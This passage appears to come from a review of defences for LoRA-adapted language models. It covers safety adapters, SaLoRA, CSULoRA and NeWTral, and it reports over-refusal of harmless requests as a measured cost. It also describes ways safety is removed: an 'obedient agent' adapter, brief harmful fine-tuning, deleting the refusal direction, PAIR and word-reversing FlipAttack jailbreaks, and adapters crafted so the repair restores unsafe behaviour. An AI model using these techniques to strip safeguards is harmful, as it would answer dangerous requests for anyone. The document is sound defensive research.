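Gudipudi, Vipparla and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing AI Safety Through the Fusion of Low Rank Adapters*, tried this on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Their task adapter was really an attack. They trained it on 30 examples that tell the model it is now an "absolutely obedient agent". They trained the safety adapter on 10 to 30 harmful prompts paired with refusals, some of them blunt and some more conversational. They then combined the two with weights that add up to 1:

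$$\Delta W = (1-\lambda)\,\Delta W_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\Delta W_{\text{safe}}$$

GPT-4 rated the replies to HEx-PHI, a set of plain harmful requests, on a scale from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of replies rated 5.

| Weight on the safety adapter ($\lambda$) | Average rating | Harmfulness rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.16 | 44.2 |
| 0.1 | 3.12 | 44.0 |
| 0.2 | 2.97 | 40.0 |
| 0.3 | 2.64 | 32.9 |
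| 0.4 | 1.14 | 2.0 |

The safety adapter had almost no effect at low weights, then suddenly dominated. The small matrix example behaves the same way. Its first output on the harmful request changes by $3.5\lambda - 1.5$, which stays below the refusal threshold until $\lambda$ reaches about 0.71.

The safety adapter may not account for all of the improvement, because raising $\lambda$ also weakens the obedient-agent adapter. The results include no run with the obedient-agent adapter at a weight of 0.6 without the safety adapter. At $\lambda = 0.4$, the model kept its MMLU score but refused many harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Some of the safety data came from XSTest, which pairs harmless requests with similar harmful ones. The over-refusal test used harmless requests from the same collection, and this overlap may have made the over-refusal worse.

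The experiment used no jailbreak prompts, and the safety adapter was given ordinary refusal training with no attacker. The result suggests that a refusal adapter can keep working when it is added to a hostile task adapter at the right weight. No one has tested whether a CAT or MixAT adapter would still resist PAIR after being combined in the same way.

#### One correction for every task

Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026) provide a second test of addition in *CSULoRA*. They fine-tuned two small chat models on data that included some unsafe answers, then compared several repairs. One repair, RESTA, adds a fixed safety vector to the damaged weights. On Llama 3.2 3B, it cut the attack success rate from 60.6% to 5.2%. But the model's average score on IFEval, the instruction-following test, fell from 83.0% to 66.5%, below the 73.6% it scored before any fine-tuning. On Gemma 3 4B,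 RESTA was about as effective but did even more damage.

Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026), in *You Snooze, You Lose*, suggest why one correction may not suit every task. For each of eight professional domains, they trained one adapter on domain data alone and another on the same data plus safety examples. The difference between the two is the correction that makes the domain adapter safe. On Qwen2.5 7B, the corrections for different domains were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.028 between pairs.

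They conclude that no fixed safety direction can repair an arbitrary adapter, but their measurement doesn't support so strong a claim. Very different weight changes can have the same effect on a model's behaviour, so a correction learned for medicine might still work for law, even if training on law would have found a different one. Their own results support this. When they repaired an adapter, the activations on harmful requests moved along the refusal direction, which they had computed once, from the base model. The fixed-direction repairs did perform badly in their tests, which is separate evidence for their conclusion.

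### Protecting safety while adding a task

Someone who trains the task adapter can try to keep it from interfering with whatever makes the model refuse. Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, do this with a fixed matrix. Before training, they run about 300 harmful requests with safe replies through the model and find the 32 output directions of each layer that carry most of the signal. They then multiply every update from the task adapter by $I - UU^\top$, where the columns of $U$ are these directions, to remove any part of the update that lies along them.

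In the matrix example, $U$ would be the refusal output, the first of the two numbers. The projection deletes the first row of $\Delta W_{\text{task}}$ and leaves the second, so the task adapter keeps its useful effect and can no longer lower refusal. In a real model the two effects are much less cleanly separated, and the projection makes training harder. Li and colleagues had to design special starting values for the adapter, because without them SaLoRA did worse on the task than ordinary LoRA.

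The SaLoRA paper fine-tuned four chat models on Alpaca, a set of harmless instructions, then tested them with plain harmful requests from AdvBench. Ordinary LoRA at rank 16 raised the rate of harmful answers from 0% to 23.7% on Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 1.4% to 11.7% on Llama 3.1 8B. With SaLoRA, the rates were 3.5% and 2.9%. On Mistral 7B, which already answered 47.8% of the requests harmfully, SaLoRA lowered the rate to 31.7%. The paper computed the protected directions from 70% of AdvBench and tested on the other 30%, which is a fairly easy test because the requests in AdvBench are so alike.

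#### Repairing a finished adapter

SaLoRA has to be in place during training. CSULoRA corrects a task adapter afterwards and needs no data. It takes the difference between the chat model and the pretrained model it came from as a guide to where safety training changed the weights. It then splits each update into four parts, according to whether the part's input directions and its output directions fall inside that difference. The part that falls inside on both sides stays as it is. CSULoRA shrinks each of the other three by the factor

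$$\gamma = \frac{E_{\text{ref}}}{E_{\text{ref}} + E}, \qquad E_{\text{ref}} = E_{\text{inside}} + 0.05\,E_{\text{total}}$$

where $E$ is the sum of the squared entries of the part in question. If the inside part has an energy of 1 and one other part has 9, then $E_{\text{ref}}$ is 1.5 and the larger part shrinks to $1.5/10.5$, or about 14% of its size. The 0.05 means that no part ever shrinks below about 5%.

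Marchenko Breneur and colleagues tested the method after fine-tuning on 19,000 harmless examples and 1,000 unsafe ones. On Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuning raised attack success from 2.7% to 60.6%, and the correction lowered it to 1.7%. The correction also reduced IFEval from 83.0% to 79.2%, still above the score before fine-tuning. On Gemma 3 4B, the correction lowered attack success from 48.9% to 1.4% with no loss on IFEval. The tests used plain AdvBench requests and scored replies by searching for refusal phrases, which doesn't distinguish a harmful answer from nonsense.

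For a model with a separate hardening adapter, the adapter is an obvious guide to use instead of the difference between the chat model and its pretrained version. It is the difference between the original and hardened weights. None of these studies tried it.

#### Translating unsafe adapters

Arazzi and colleagues built a way to repair a downloaded task adapter without its training data. They train a network, NeWTral, on pairs of adapters, one trained with safety data and one without, to turn the weights of the unsafe adapter into something like those of the safe one. The system combines two such networks. One makes small changes that preserve expertise, while the other makes large changes that stop harmful answers but push the adapters for all domains towards nearly the same weights. A third network sets how much of each version to use, based on simple statistics of each matrix.

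They worked with seven pretrained models that had no safety training, so whether the combined model refuses depends only on the adapter. They also ran two jailbreaks, the broadest attack test of the four studies. One of them, FlipAttack, reverses the order of the words in a request. The table gives success rates averaged over the paper's three judges and all seven models.

| Test | Untreated adapter (%) | After NeWTral (%) |
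|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful questions | 69.7 | 13.3 |
| PAIR | 69.6 | 34.0 |
| FlipAttack | 78.0 | 30.0 |

The repair works much better on plain questions than on jailbreaks. The paper also doesn't make clear whether PAIR ran a new search against the repaired models, because it describes the same prompts being used against both the untreated and the repaired models.

The gains shrank further on 14 adapters from Hugging Face, where the share of replies that were both harmful and coherent fell from 49.2% to 34.9%. Five of the 14 were made to remove refusals from chat models, but the team had to attach them to pretrained models, so the test doesn't show how they behave in normal use.

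#### Conflicting results

The other three studies barely test jailbreaks. Gudipudi and colleagues and Marchenko Breneur and colleagues used only plain harmful requests. Li and colleagues ran one jailbreak test. They optimised a GCG suffix on Vicuna and Llama 2 and appended it to AdvBench requests for Llama 3.1 8B. SaLoRA's harmful rate stayed close to the model's rate before fine-tuning. A suffix made on other models is a weak attack, so this result is little evidence of how SaLoRA would perform against a determined attacker.

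The methods also look worse when other teams test them. In the CSULoRA experiments, SaLoRA left attack success at 40.6% on Llama 3.2 and 54.6% on Gemma 3, which for Gemma was higher than with no protection. Those runs used 64 safety examples instead of about 300, and the fine-tuning data contained unsafe answers, which the original SaLoRA experiments had not included. In Arazzi and colleagues' tests, SaLoRA made almost no difference (54.5% against 54.1% for the untreated adapter), and CSULoRA reduced the rate only to 43.6%. Each of these comparisons comes from a team with a rival method, and nobody has compared all the methods under one neutral set-up.

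### What later fine-tuning does to merged hardening

Suppose the developer merges the hardening and a user then trains a task adapter on top. The weights become

$$W = (W_0 + \Delta W_{\text{hard}}) + \Delta W_{\text{task}}$$

which is the same sum as before. The only difference is that the task adapter has learned its update with the hardening in place. That might help, since the training starts from a model that refuses under attack, but ordinary task data gives the optimiser no reason to preserve this. Li and colleagues argue that harmless training examples also activate the parts of the weights that safety depends on, so their gradients disturb those parts.

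For ordinary chat models, the measured losses range from severe to nothing:

- Six gradient steps on purely harmful examples were enough for Qi and colleagues to undo most of Llama 2's refusals.
- With 5% unsafe examples in the data, Llama 3.2 3B lost more than half of its refusals in the CSULoRA experiments.
- One pass through harmless Alpaca data did less damage, though Llama 2's harmful rate still reached 31.7% with a rank-32 adapter.
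- After five passes through harmless data with checkable answers, two models with eight billion parameters ended about as harmful as they had started.

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four chat models on mathematics, science and reading-comprehension tasks and tested them on 1,840 harmful questions after every pass. Harmfulness generally rose during the first two passes and then fell, though the smallest model, with one billion parameters, still ended up more harmful. Practitioners usually keep the checkpoint with the best task score, which tended to be the last one. The Alpaca figures come from a single pass, so they may reflect the models near their most harmful, although Alpaca is a different kind of data.

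Some of the measured erosion may also be judge error. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that models trained to answer with a single letter or word also answered harmful questions that way, and the judge, Llama Guard 3, marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. Conclusions about the effect of fine-tuning also changed with the set of harmful questions.

None of these experiments starts from a model hardened with CAT, LAT, MixAT or circuit breakers, so it is unknown how quickly harmless fine-tuning erodes that kind of robustness. Resistance to jailbreaks could fade well before ordinary refusals do, since it seems harder to encode in the weights. A user who fine-tunes a hardened model should rerun the jailbreak tests afterwards, since testing only plain harmful requests could miss the loss.

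### Who controls the adapter

On an open model, hardening works only if whoever holds the weights chooses to keep it. That person can leave out a separate adapter or set its strength to zero, download the original model if the adapter was merged, or remove the refusal direction. Hardening is still useful to a company that runs an open model for its own customers, because the company wants the protection and its customers can't access the weights.

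When a provider serves a model through a chat window or API, customers send text and cannot choose which adapter the server loads. Keeping the adapter separate is then a convenience for the provider, which can replace it when a new attack appears without shipping a new model, or lower its scale $\lambda$ for a customer whose harmless work keeps triggering refusals. Jailbreaks that need only a chat window remain possible.

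The problem of combined adapters returns if the provider lets customers fine-tune. Gudipudi and colleagues built their obedient-agent data from ten examples that earlier researchers had used to jailbreak both Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, whose weights OpenAI has never published. But the provider has options that a downloader lacks. It holds both the customer's data and its own safety data, so it can train on the two together. In Arazzi and colleagues' comparison, this was the most effective approach by far. It left attack success at 2.0%, compared with 71.4% for adapters trained on domain data alone, and kept about as much of the domain knowledge as NeWTral. The provider can also attack the combined model before deploying it, and decline to load an adapter that fails.

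Accepting finished adapters from outsiders is riskier. Arazzi and colleagues simulated a publisher who has a copy of NeWTral and optimises an adapter so that the repair turns it back into the unsafe version. After the repair, the model answered 85.0% of harmful questions with this adapter, against 2.5% with the same adapter without the manipulation. The tampering could be detected because it had moved the weights in almost the opposite direction to the repair, but this requires a reference copy of the adapter, which a provider that receives only the finished file would not normally have.
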